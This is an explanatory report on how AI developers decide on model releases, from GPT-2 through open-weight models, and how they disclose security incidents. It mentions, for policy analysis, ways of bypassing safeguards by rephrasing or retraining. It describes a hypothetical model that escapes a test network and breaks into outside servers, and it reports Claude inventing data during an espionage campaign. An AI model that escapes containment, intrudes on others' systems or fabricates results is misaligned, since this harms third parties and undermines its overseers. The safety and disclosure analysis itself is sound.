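# How AI developers decide on model releases and disclose security incidents

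## Release decisions, security incidents and disclosure: the basic terms

A handful of companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the most capable AI models. Each decides, mostly by its own rules, whether anyone outside the company may use a new model and what to disclose after a security failure. Governments have only recently begun to limit either choice. The two decisions are connected because how a company releases a model determines what it can do after an incident. A developer can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, but not one it has published on the internet as a file.

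A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. That level changes every few months, which makes it hard to use in a law, so lawmakers instead measure the computing used in training. California's SB 53 sets the threshold at more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The full text is in *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in AGORA, an online collection of AI laws.

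The main thing a developer releases or withholds is the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. During training, a computer runs the model on a huge number of examples and keeps adjusting these numbers to improve the outputs. The model's abilities are stored in the weights, not in code that a programmer could read and correct. The weights fit in a file, and anyone with the file and powerful enough hardware can run the model.

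Developers protect a model by training it to refuse certain requests, which changes its weights, and by running filters and monitoring on their own servers. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) explains that anyone who holds the weights can run the model without those filters and can retrain it until it stops refusing.

### The range of release

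*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) replaces the division between open and closed models with a scale of six levels: fully closed, staged, hosted, available through a programming interface, downloadable, and fully open. Outsiders can study and audit a more open system more easily, but its developer has less control over it. Most decisions about frontier models involve four of these levels.

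Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that built it, for example to write code or help develop its successor. The developer can end this use by cutting the model's permissions, stopping it or deleting its weights, but it cannot undo what the model has already done, such as changing an outside server. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) argue that internal deployment deserves far more attention than it gets, because the most advanced systems exist inside companies first and some may never be released. They think it plausible that companies use such systems with incomplete safeguards and little scrutiny, but say that no public evidence settles the question.

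Under restricted access, the developer chooses the outside users, perhaps a government institute and a few security firms. If those users reach the model on the developer's servers, the developer can end their access by closing their accounts. Giving vetted users the weights is much riskier. Solaiman called gated downloads unreliable because the developer cannot fully monitor whether a recipient passes the file on. In 2022, Stability AI planned to release its image generator Stable Diffusion in steps, first as a hosted version and then as downloadable weights. The weights leaked 12 days after the hosted version appeared.

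Paid access opens the model to nearly anyone who accepts the terms. Customers use a website or an API (application programming interface), which lets their software send requests to the developer's servers, while the weights stay with the developer. Policy researchers call this kind of arrangement structured access, and *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) explains that developers use it so they can enforce their rules of use, monitor customers and revoke access. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists actions that whoever runs a model can take, including logging activity, filtering harmful content, flagging abnormal use and shutting the system down. Even so, users can sometimes get a forbidden answer by rephrasing the request or splitting it into harmless-looking pieces, and the developer cannot take back an answer that a customer has already saved.

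An open-weight release publishes the weights for anyone to download. Here Zhang locates the boundary that matters. Before it, the developer can update filters, revoke access, watch for abuse or turn the system off; after it, none of these options exists. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a policy study of open-weight models, makes the same point and adds that users can bypass the built-in safeguards by further training. A developer may take down its own copy and publish a safer successor, but neither step touches the copies on other people's disks. There are good reasons to publish anyway. Researchers can examine and adapt the model without asking permission, and fewer companies control who benefits from it. (Solaiman's "fully open" level adds the training data and the rest of the system's components. That helps researchers a great deal and makes no difference to recall.)

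A staged release moves a model along this range in steps, by model size or by group of users, with a review between steps. The review is useful only while the developer can still stop the release. If the last step is to publish the weights, anything the developer learns afterwards can only inform the next model.

### Three kinds of incident

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a flaw from an incident. A flaw is a set of conditions that allows somebody or something to violate a safety or security policy. An incident is an event that has already caused harm, loss or a violation. In security incidents at AI companies, both the intruder and the target matter a great deal.

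An intrusion is an incident in which outsiders gain access to a developer's systems, data or models. Suppose a criminal group buys an employee's password and copies a list of customers. The company and those customers are both victims, and the company has the same reasons to keep quiet as a bank that has been burgled. If the group also copies the weights of an unreleased model, it gets the same access to the model that an open-weight release would have given it.

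A developer can also be the source of an intrusion, when its model, under test, in training or in use, enters someone else's systems without authorisation. This happened to the model-hosting company Hugging Face in July 2026. In a smaller, hypothetical case, a developer gives a new model a security exercise on a closed test network, and the model gets out and enters the server of an unrelated payroll firm. The firm may see that somebody broke in but have no way to find out who. The developer has the records that would identify the intruder, but it also has the most to lose by disclosing them.

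Misuse by customers is another category. For example, a man with an ordinary account might have a model write messages that look as if they came from a bank, then use them to steal passwords. He chose to commit the crime, and the developer's part is to notice and close his account. If he used a model with open weights, there is no account to close, and the developer may never hear of the theft.

A break-in by a model is misuse if a person wanted it and an intrusion by the developer's model if no one did. If a customer asks a model to find a hotel room and the model breaks into the hotel's booking system to get one, that is an intrusion by the model, like the payroll case, because no one wanted the break-in, even though the model was working for a customer.

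### Who hears of it, and how late

Disclosing an incident involves at least three audiences with different needs, though companies tend to say they "disclosed" it as if this were a single act.

The affected party needs to know quickly which machines and data are involved and which passwords to change. A government needs enough detail to judge whether other organisations are in danger and whether the company broke a rule, and it can receive in confidence facts that would be unsafe to publish. The public, which includes customers, competitors and independent researchers, needs an account that it can compare with what the company promised. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) separates public documents, such as system cards (which developers publish with a model to report its tests, risks and safeguards), from private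 periodic reports to regulators. It weighs the benefits of disclosure against its risks for each kind of information, and one could do the same for each audience. A public notice may help an attacker while the vulnerability is still unfixed, but that is a poor reason not to tell the owner of the compromised server.

How late a disclosure is depends on which of four dates the delay is measured from. Occurrence is when the event took place. The first warning sign is the earliest signal that, in hindsight, pointed to it. Detection is when someone recognised that an intrusion had happened, and attribution is when investigators established who or what was responsible.

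Take the payroll firm again, and suppose that the developer tells the firm, the authorities and the public all on 24 April.

| Date | Event | Days until disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March | Occurrence: the model enters the payroll firm's server | 52 |
| 9 March | First warning sign: an automatic alert flags odd traffic, and nobody reads it | 46 |
| 2 April | Detection: an engineer finds traces of the break-in and suspects that a hacker took over the test machines | 22 |
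| 20 April | Attribution: the company establishes that its own model did it | 4 |

The developer can truthfully say that it informed everyone within four days of confirming the cause, even though the payroll firm had a compromised server for more than seven weeks without being warned. A reporting clock, the time a rule allows between a starting event and the report, can be ambiguous in the same way. SB 53, in the text that AGORA reproduces, allows 15 days from "discovering" an incident of the kinds it covers. Under a 15-day limit, the developer in this example would be a week late if discovery means detection, but would have 11 days to spare if it means attribution.

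Which of the four dates to count from depends on the purpose. Counting from occurrence shows how long the victim was exposed, but it includes days when the company could not have known. Counting from the warning sign tests the company's monitoring, but somewhat unfairly, because an alert that looks obvious in April may have been one of thousands in March. Counting from detection is probably the best single measure of candour, because from then on the company knows that something is wrong and chooses whether to speak. Attribution is the weakest starting point, because a slow investigation postpones the start of the count. If the developer had told the payroll firm in April and the public in late May, there would be two delays to measure from each date instead of one.

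### Coordinated vulnerability disclosure

In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, a person who finds a security flaw in software reports it privately to the maker, allows time for a repair, and only then publishes it. The maker hears before other affected parties because it can produce the repair. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) traces the custom back about 30 years, and American and European rules now require it in several sectors.

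CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that mediates between finders and makers, gives the reasoning in *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*. Announcing a hole before users can do anything about it gives attackers an advantage until users can act. The work therefore follows this order: discovery, a report to the maker, verification of the report, a repair, a public notice, and installation of the repair by users. Throughout, participants ask what they should do and "Who else needs to know what, and when?" Evidence that attackers are already using the hole is a reason to publish sooner.

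Confidentiality also needs a time limit, or a maker could leave a report unaddressed indefinitely. According to CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process*, the centre plans to publish 45 days after it first tries to contact the maker, unless it has negotiated another date with the person who reported the vulnerability. If the maker never answers, the centre sends a reminder, tries to warn the companies that build on the product, and publishes anyway.

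All this suits a fault in ordinary software, such as a web server. The maker can reproduce the fault, change the code and release a new numbered version, and outsiders can confirm that the old attack no longer works. If a researcher finds a prompt that gets a model to give instructions it should refuse to give, there is no faulty line of code to correct. Cattell and colleagues point out that the developer may have to retrain the model, change its design or narrow its purpose. Even then, the developer can seldom say that the problem is gone, only that it has become rarer.

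Even showing that a problem exists takes more work. Models give varying answers and everyone expects some bad ones, so a single failure proves little. Cattell and colleagues draw a comparison with spam filters, where a report of one missed message is nearly useless but a report of an easy way to get any message through is valuable. Users of a hosted model usually cannot see which version they are using, and once the developer has changed it, outsiders cannot reproduce the original behaviour or test the fix. With open weights, the developer can publish a corrected model but cannot make anyone switch to it.

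It is also unclear who "the maker" is, because a wording that works on one company's model often works on its rivals' models too. Longpre and colleagues surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found that recipients do not pass reports on by default, so whoever finds a shared flaw has to notify each developer separately. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 companies and found that 36% offered no channel for reports and only 18% explicitly mentioned risks specific to AI.

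Longpre and colleagues try to fix this with FLARE-AI, a single form that can send the same report to several developers, databases and coordinators. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, CERT/CC will review reports submitted this way and, where warranted, arrange disclosure with every affected company. This should help when a flaw affects several developers, but it doesn't make a model's behaviour easier to fix.

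An intrusion by a developer's model involves both kinds of problem. The hole in the payroll firm's server is an ordinary software flaw, so the long-standing practice applies: the finder tells the owner, lets the owner fix it, and then publishes the details. The model's readiness to leave its test network and exploit the flaw is a problem of behaviour. No patch marks the point at which that behaviour has been fixed, so a developer that waits for a fix before publishing may wait indefinitely.

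### Deciding, telling and checking

The releases and security failures since 2019 raise three questions: who decides whether to release a model, whom a developer must tell (rather than chooses to tell) when security fails, and how soon it must tell them. For most of that time, developers have made the release decision themselves, and they also run most of the tests on which it is based.

The last question is who can check a developer's account. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that policymakers have limited access to information about how developers test and monitor their models, and that there are no standardised external audits of whether companies follow their own safety policies. Charnock and colleagues also found limited outside oversight of internal deployments. In the payroll case, every date in the table except perhaps the first comes from the developer's own records,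 so checking those dates depends on whether anyone else can see the records.

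## Staged and withheld releases from GPT-2 to open-weight models, 2019 to 2025

In February 2019, OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 and withheld most of it. Axios' *Keeping AI away from the bad guys* (2019) described this as the first known case of a major research group keeping AI work secret on safety grounds. The debate that followed included many of the arguments now made about publishing model weights.

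### GPT-2 in four sizes

OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from the internet, and the model could continue an opening line with several paragraphs of fairly coherent text. Its largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that make up a model's weights. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed the misuses that worried the company: misleading news, impersonation, fake or abusive posts on social media, and automated spam and phishing. OpenAI therefore published a version about a twelfth of the full size and withheld the training data, the training code and the weights of the larger versions.

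OpenAI acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce the full model. It hoped only to limit how many did so at first and to give the field time for discussion, and it said it was not sure that withholding the model was the right decision. In February it had no schedule for further releases and promised only to discuss the strategy again in six months. It announced the plan to release in stages in May, when it released the second size of the model.

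| Month in 2019 | Parameters | Share of full size | Main ground OpenAI gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% | Researchers could experiment with a much weaker model |
| May | 355 million | 23% | Many others could already train a model this capable |
| August | 774 million | 50% | Monitoring had found useful applications and no malicious ones |
| November | 1.5 billion | 100% | Readers found its text barely more credible than the previous size's |

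(OpenAI's first posts gave slightly lower counts for the three smaller versions.)

Between releases, four outside research groups studied the models, including the unreleased full version. Researchers at Cornell University tested whether people believed news articles that GPT-2 had written. OpenAI reported in August that 72% of one group of readers judged them credible, against 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had selected some of the samples, as a propagandist presumably would, so the 72% figure reflects human selection as well as GPT-2's writing. The Middlebury Institute's terrorism centre retrained GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist positions and showed that it could then produce propaganda for each. A group at the University of Oregon looked for biases, and one at the University of Texas at Austin studied whether software could still recognise GPT-2's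 text after retraining.

By November, OpenAI had built a detector that caught about 95% of the largest model's text, but OpenAI thought a detector in real use would need at least 99.9% accuracy. If a detector also mislabels 5% of human writing, a site with a million human-written posts a day will wrongly flag 50,000 of them.

The Cornell group's readers also scored the models' credibility out of 10. The full model got 6.91, the half-size one 6.72 and the 355-million version 6.07, so the August release of the half-size model had already made most of the gain public. OpenAI had also seen no strong evidence of misuse, but this does not show whether its caution had worked or the danger had been slight all along. For most of the nine months only the smaller versions were public, and OpenAI admitted that it could not know of every threat.

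### The case against the delay

Some critics thought that OpenAI wanted attention. François Chollet, who created the programming library Keras, called the decision a fear-mongering publicity stunt, according to VentureBeat. In a post reproduced by The Next Web, the language researcher Matt Gardner complained that journalists had seen the large model while no researcher he knew of had. He had a point, since OpenAI let reporters from Axios and elsewhere try the program in February and announced its research partnerships only in May. For those three months, few of the people best qualified to judge OpenAI's worry could do so, though this doesn't show that the worry was insincere.

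A more serious objection is that the delay obstructed research. Anima Anandkumar, Nvidia's director of machine learning research, said that the delay hurt students and academics with the fewest resources and would do little to stop a malicious group from copying the work. Vanya Cohen, a recent master's graduate who had made an open replica of GPT-2, argued in MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) that withholding the model slowed countermeasures more than copying, because such models were the best tools for detecting text they had generated. OpenAI had partly addressed this objection in May by publishing a large set of samples from all four model sizes, which anyone could use to train a detector.

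Hugh Zhang, an editor at the online AI magazine The Gradient, argued in *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019) that OpenAI should publish GPT-2, perhaps after a short delay with a fixed end date. He distinguished destructive technologies, such as chemical weapons, from deceptive ones, such as photo editing, and considered GPT-2 deceptive. He argued that society has to restrict access to chemical weapons because knowing about them doesn't protect anyone, whereas people who know about Photoshop stop trusting every photograph. An opposing essay in the same magazine, *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, replied that fake media had never been so easy to produce and that people had never relied so much on social media for the truth. Zhang's distinction fits GPT-2 better than later models, which can help someone break into a computer as well as write a persuasive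 letter.

Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought that staging GPT-2's release did little good because the work was so easy to replicate, but that it would give later projects an option to consider. By August, Hugging Face and the Allen Institute for AI had followed with similar staged releases. But by then more than five groups had told OpenAI that they had replicated GPT-2, Nvidia had trained a version more than five times as large, and Cohen had his replica. The staged release had delayed comparable models by roughly six months, and probably by less for a well-funded group.

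OpenAI had also chosen its own partners. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) warned that assessors in such arrangements may fear losing their early access if they publish unflattering results. It proposed that a neutral board decide who gets access during a staged release.

Solaiman placed the main language models of 2018 to 2022 on a scale from closed to open release. Those with fewer than six billion parameters tended to be more open, while more powerful ones, especially from large companies, tended to be closed. OpenAI offered GPT-2's successor, GPT-3, through an API, which avoided the irreversible last step of a staged release. The most open models came from groups founded to release models openly, such as the volunteer collective EleutherAI. Companies that sell access also have a commercial reason to withhold their weights, so the trend is weak evidence of how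 much safety concerns influenced these decisions.

### The LLaMA leak

In February 2023, Meta offered downloadable model weights, but only to people it approved. *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) announced four models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, small enough for researchers without large computing budgets to study. Meta reviewed applications from universities, governments, civil society and industry laboratories case by case, and the licence prohibited commercial use.

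Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February. On 3 March someone posted the weights on the message board 4chan as a torrent, according to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* reported that Meta did not deny the leak and defended its approach. Meta also had the code-hosting site GitHub take down a copy on copyright grounds. It could not remove the torrent this way, because torrent users share a file directly between their computers and there is no central copy to take down.

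The leak confirmed Solaiman's warning about gated downloads. The risk of a leak grows quickly with the number of recipients. If each of 1,000 recipients independently has a 1-in-1,000 chance of passing the file on, the chance that none of them does is 0.999^1000, or about 37%, which leaves a 63% chance of a leak. With ten recipients, the chance of a leak is only about 1%. This may help explain why nobody had published the full GPT-2 by August 2019, although OpenAI's partners already had access to it. LLaMA was probably also more tempting to leak.

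In June, US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the leading members of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023), wrote to Mark Zuckerberg that the LLaMA leak was predictable and that Meta appeared to have made no meaningful assessment of the risk beforehand. They asked how many people Meta had approved for access and whether it had considered an API instead. As an example of the danger, they said LLaMA had written a note from someone's supposed son asking for money to get out of trouble, which OpenAI's ChatGPT had refused to write. The senators acknowledged that open models benefit research and competition, but experts who spoke to VentureBeat considered the letter a threat to open-source AI.

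### The argument over open weights

Meta published Llama 2 openly in July 2023 rather than restricting access more tightly. By then, its rivals were keeping their best models on their own servers. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, argued that some future models would be too dangerous to publish, at least at first. Developers cannot recall a published model, and users can remove its safeguards. The researchers warned that users could also train in new dangerous abilities, so a model's good behaviour in tests before release is no guide to what people will later make it do.

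They also explained why the usual defence of open-source software may not hold for open models. When a programmer publishes code, outsiders find the flaws and the maintainer fixes them, and on balance this has helped defenders more than attackers. Flaws in an open model are hard to fix, users need not install the fix, and anyone who wants to exploit a flaw has reason to keep the old version. Seger and colleagues did not think that models of 2023 had reached the level of extreme risk. They thought that safer arrangements, such as special access for researchers and auditors, could provide many of the benefits of openness.

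Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, agreed that publication is irreversible and monitoring weak, but they gave more weight to the benefits. Several of them worked for organisations that publish open models, including Meta and Hugging Face. A hospital can run an open model on its own machines without sending patient records to a developer. A scientist can repeat an experiment years later, which is impossible if a company has retired the model. Their main complaint was that warnings about open models seldom compared them with existing alternatives. They argued that release decisions should depend on marginal risk, the risk that an open model adds to what people can already do with closed models or older tools such as web search.

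*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises their test in six steps. The senators' example of a fraudster who uses LLaMA to write to parents, posing as their child in trouble, is a convenient case for trying the test.

1. **Specify the threat.** A fraudster of ordinary skill sends such messages to thousands of parents and hopes that a few will pay.
2. **Estimate the risk without open models.** Fraudsters can write these messages themselves or copy an old one. Closed models help as well, and the senators' own letter noted that people had used ChatGPT in phishing campaigns.
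3. **Examine the existing defences.** Spam filters stop some messages, banks question some payments, and some parents telephone the child. A phone call or a bank's check works equally well whoever wrote the message.
4. **Look for evidence of added risk.** One model's refusal and another's compliance is not enough. A researcher would have to measure whether more parents pay, or how many more people a fraudster can reach in a day.
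5. **Ask how hard the added risk is to defend against.** Filters and banks may cope with more messages of the same kind. If the model imitates how each child writes, parents lose a clue that they rely on.
6. **State the assumptions and uncertainties.** This analysis assumes that writing is not the hard part of the fraud. A model that could carry on the whole conversation by itself would change the answer.

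By this measure, the single letter adds little risk, but nobody can tell how much automated, personal conversations add without measuring it. Kapoor and colleagues similarly surveyed seven kinds of misuse, including disinformation, cyberattacks and biological weapons, and found that past studies had mostly failed to assess marginal risk clearly. This gap in the evidence doesn't show that the risk is low.

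The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest, because Kapoor and colleagues mostly wrote about existing models and evidence, while Seger and colleagues mostly wrote about future models. They differ over what to do when the evidence is missing. A developer worried about fraud can publish a model, watch what happens and hold back the next one if things go badly, but evidence from use comes too late if the feared harm is a biological weapon. However, blocking publication whenever harm is possible would rule out nearly every capable model, whatever the benefits.

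The choice of baseline also matters. Suppose each of ten successive open models is 5% more capable on some dangerous task than the one before. Each adds only a little, but the tenth is 63% above the starting point. A developer who compares a new model only with the latest open rival would miss this cumulative increase. The second step of the test avoids this problem by assessing the risk in a world without open models.

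### Testing an open model by making it dangerous

Seger and colleagues had recommended that developers assess what a model can do both before and after harmful retraining. OpenAI did this in 2025 before publishing the weights of gpt-oss. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) call the method malicious fine-tuning in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. The developer retrains its own model, as an attacker might, to be as capable as possible in a dangerous field.

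They did this in two fields, using reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. For biology, they collected tasks related to creating biological threats and let the model browse the web. For cybersecurity, they trained it on capture-the-flag exercises, in which a player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text.

In both fields, the retrained gpt-oss still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below "High", a capability threshold in its safety framework. Compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss might add slightly to what people could do in biology but did not substantially advance the frontier. Wallace and colleagues say these results contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

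This is a much better test than checking whether the finished model refuses dangerous requests, because an attacker would train away refusals first. But gpt-oss could still carry more risk than o3 despite being less capable, because OpenAI keeps control of o3 but not of gpt-oss. The "worst case" is also only the worst that OpenAI's own team achieved with 2025 methods. Other people can keep the weights indefinitely and may find better methods.

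### What withholding buys

Open models have tended to trail the best closed ones. If the lag is a few months, a developer at the frontier that withholds its weights delays the spread of an ability by about that long. Withholding them causes almost no delay if equally capable open models already exist, and OpenAI made a similar argument for the second GPT-2 release and again for gpt-oss.

The value of a few months' delay then depends on what defenders can do in that time. For example, a developer might have a closed model that is very good at finding holes in common software, expect open models to match it in four months, and let software makers use it first. If they need three months to repair their products and get customers to install the repairs, they finish before everybody else has an equivalent tool. If they need six, attackers have two months to use such a tool while the holes are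 still open. Where there is no repair to make, as with much of the help that a model might give towards a biological weapon, the delay limits the number of people with access for four months but has little lasting benefit.

The lag between open and closed models on general tests is only a rough guide to the lag in a specific skill. An open model can be months behind overall but already equal in the one skill that matters, or equal overall but months behind in that skill. The lag also doesn't account for theft, since someone who copies a closed model's weights ends the delay at once. LLaMA's weights leaked a week after their restricted release.

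## Security failures and what developers disclosed, 2023 to 2025

Meta could not have hidden the LLaMA leak, because anyone could download the file. Most security failures are not publicly visible, so the developer has to decide whether to disclose them. For most of the period from 2023 to 2025, no AI-specific law in the United States or Europe governed that decision. Developers followed general data-protection law where customers' data was involved and otherwise used their own judgement. OpenAI had two different kinds of security failure in early 2023, and it disclosed one within days but kept the other from the public.

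### The ChatGPT bug of March 2023

At 1 a.m. Pacific time on 20 March 2023, OpenAI made a server change that triggered a bug in an open-source library ChatGPT used to fetch stored user data. Some requests then returned other users' data. Users saw the titles of strangers' conversations in their own chat history, and OpenAI took ChatGPT offline.

OpenAI published its account, *March 20 ChatGPT outage*, the same week. By then it had found a worse problem. The bug might also have revealed payment details of 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active during a nine-hour window. These details included names, email addresses and the last four digits of credit cards, but not full card numbers. OpenAI explained the fault step by step, described the two ways a subscriber could have seen another person's details, and acknowledged that the same thing might have happened before 20 March. It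 also contacted the affected users and sent the library's maintainers a patch. The disclosure was prompt and thorough, except that it gave a percentage rather than the number of people affected.

OpenAI handled regulators less well. The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, gives a company 72 hours to notify the authorities of a breach. According to *Italian DPA Fines OpenAI for GDPR Non-Compliance* (Chiara, 2025), OpenAI notified the Irish regulator in time and assumed that it would inform the other European regulators. OpenAI emailed 440 affected Italian users but never notified Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, which opened its investigation after reading press reports. A company with a European base can deal mainly with the regulator in the country where it is based, but OpenAI had no such base until February 2024. The Garante held that OpenAI should have notified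 every European authority whose residents the bug affected.

The Garante fined OpenAI €15 million in late 2024, but only €320,000 of that was for the missing notification, according to Lewis Silkin's *OpenAI faces €15 million fine as the Italian Garante strikes again* (2025). A Rome court annulled the whole fine in March 2026, but PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close* attributes the ruling almost entirely to a procedural point, so the annulment is weak evidence that OpenAI had reported properly.

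South Korea's rule was stricter, requiring companies to report a leak within 24 hours of recognising it. The bug affected 687 Korean users. The Korean regulator concluded that OpenAI had not neglected normal precautions and penalised only the failure to report in time, according to The Asia Business Daily's *User Personal Information Leak*. The fine was 3.6 million won, about $3,000, according to Asia IP's *South Korea's PIPC imposes administrative sanctions on OpenAI* (2023).

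### The break-in that OpenAI kept quiet

Also in early 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details from a forum where employees discussed the company's newest technology. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. The fullest account is The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a reprint of the New York Times report that made the break-in public in July 2024. The report relies on two anonymous sources.

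At a company meeting in April 2023, OpenAI's executives told employees that an internal forum had been hacked. They also told the board, as Jackson reported in *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked* (2024). They did not tell the public, the FBI or any other law enforcement agency.

According to the two sources, the executives saw no need for a public announcement because the hacker had stolen no information about customers or partners. They also believed the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government, so they did not consider the theft a threat to national security.

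The point about customers matches general breach-notification law, which protects personal data rather than research ideas. Securities law puts its disclosure duties mainly on companies with publicly traded shares, and OpenAI was not one. The argument about the hacker is weaker, because the FBI was better placed than OpenAI to look for ties to a foreign government, and a private individual can also sell stolen secrets to a government.

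Some employees feared that China or another adversary could steal OpenAI's technology in the same way. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who managed technical work on preventing serious harm from future AI, sent the board a memo after the break-in. He argued that OpenAI was not doing enough to stop the Chinese government and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI fired him in spring 2024. Aschenbrenner said the company's stated reason was a leak of other information, but the real motive was political. OpenAI denied that his security concerns had led to his dismissal and disputed many of his later claims about its work. While the break-in stayed secret, nobody outside the company could judge whether his criticism of its security was right.

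OpenAI's silence about the 2023 breach may have done the public little harm at the time. The hacker took conversations about models, not the weights, and in 2024 Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, told the New York Times that even the theft of her own company's latest technology would probably not be very harmful to society. But that defence depends on how capable the technology is, and in 2023 OpenAI, which had been careless with its secrets, also decided how much they mattered.

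### A breach at a supplier

OpenAI's next case was a breach at Mixpanel, an analytics firm that recorded how people used OpenAI's website for API customers. In November 2025 an attacker copied some of Mixpanel's data, including names, email addresses, approximate locations and browser details. The attacker got no chats, passwords or payment details, according to OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025).

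OpenAI said Mixpanel discovered the intrusion on 9 November, but SiliconANGLE's *Mixpanel breach compromises some OpenAI API users’ account data* (2025) gives the date as 8 November. Mixpanel gave OpenAI the affected data on 25 November, and OpenAI published its notice the next day. OpenAI warned users to expect phishing messages and stopped using Mixpanel.

OpenAI's one-day turnaround is hard to fault, although Mixpanel had told OpenAI of its investigation earlier, on a date not given in the notice. OpenAI warned the public 17 days after Mixpanel discovered the incident, and during that time an attacker could already have been sending customers convincing emails.

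On 19 December, OpenAI corrected the notice, which had mentioned only API users. The breach had also affected a limited number of ChatGPT users who had contacted the help centre or logged in to the API website. OpenAI said it had notified all of them in its first round of messages, so the correction mattered mainly to outsiders trying to understand the breach's extent.

### Anthropic's report on GTG-1002

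In November 2025, Anthropic reported that customers had used its model, Claude, to break into other organisations. Anthropic itself had not been breached. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), it attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group it labelled GTG-1002. The group had targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and had succeeded in a handful of cases.

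Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September and spent ten days working out its extent. During that time it banned accounts, worked with the authorities and notified affected organisations "as appropriate", so it may not have told all 30. It disclosed the campaign publicly on 13 November, about two months after detection. Warning people who can act before telling everyone else is sensible and resembles coordinated vulnerability disclosure.

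Anthropic said it published the report to help companies, governments and researchers strengthen their defences. It estimated that Claude had done 80 to 90% of the tactical work, but said Claude had often overstated its findings and sometimes invented data, which made it less useful to the attackers. The next day Anthropic corrected the figure in its summary of the report from thousands of requests per second to thousands of requests in total, often several per second.

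Security researchers had a more basic complaint, that Anthropic's report gave defenders too little usable information. Reports on intrusions usually include indicators of compromise, such as the addresses of the attackers' computers or traces of their tools, which other organisations can look for on their own networks. Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, pointed out that Anthropic had published none, so defenders could not tell whether they too had been victims. The British researcher Kevin Beaumont also found nothing in it that defenders could act on, according to CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*.

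Jacob Klein, the head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team, replied that the company had shared indicators with technology firms, research laboratories and others that had information-sharing agreements with it. Publishing them might have helped the attackers hide their activity, though Klein did not give this as a reason. Private sharing works well for the organisations included in it, but a chemical manufacturer with no such agreement and no warning from Anthropic could not check its own network for the indicators.

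Critics also wanted to know how much difference the AI had made. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but said that defenders still didn't know which tasks AI had sped up or how often people had to step in. Klein partly answered this when he told CyberScoop that people had built the software that directed Claude, which was the hardest part, and had reviewed Claude's work between steps. He estimated that the campaign would have needed about ten people without AI. His account gives AI a smaller role than Anthropic's summary, which called the campaign the first large cyberattack "executed without substantial human intervention".

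The attribution to China is also hard to check. Klein cited the choice of targets, the fact that the attackers kept office hours, and overlaps with earlier Chinese operations, but said he could not reveal all the evidence. Tiffany Saade, a researcher at Cisco, found it odd that a Chinese state group would choose a closely monitored American model, and suggested the attackers may have wanted people to notice.

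Despite these gaps, Anthropic disclosed more than any rule seems to have required at the time. It continued to publish such reports, and its *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) described further espionage and criminal campaigns. A report like this is easier to publish than an account of a break-in at the developer itself, because the company is describing someone else's wrongdoing and its own success in catching it.

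### Sharing among competitors

Developers can also tell one another about security problems. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry-supported non-profit whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All of them signed a voluntary agreement in March 2025. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists what it covers:

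- **Vulnerabilities:** flaws that could compromise a model's safety or security, such as prompts that get past its safeguards.
- **Threats:** attempts to gain unauthorised access to models or manipulate them, including information about possible attackers.
- **Capabilities of concern:** abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to develop biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

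Members may use what they receive only for safety and security purposes, such as testing models or detecting attacks. It isn't clear that the agreement would have covered the 2023 forum break-in, since the hacker took discussions about models but didn't gain access to the models themselves. The agreement is also voluntary, so OpenAI could have said nothing even if the break-in had been covered.

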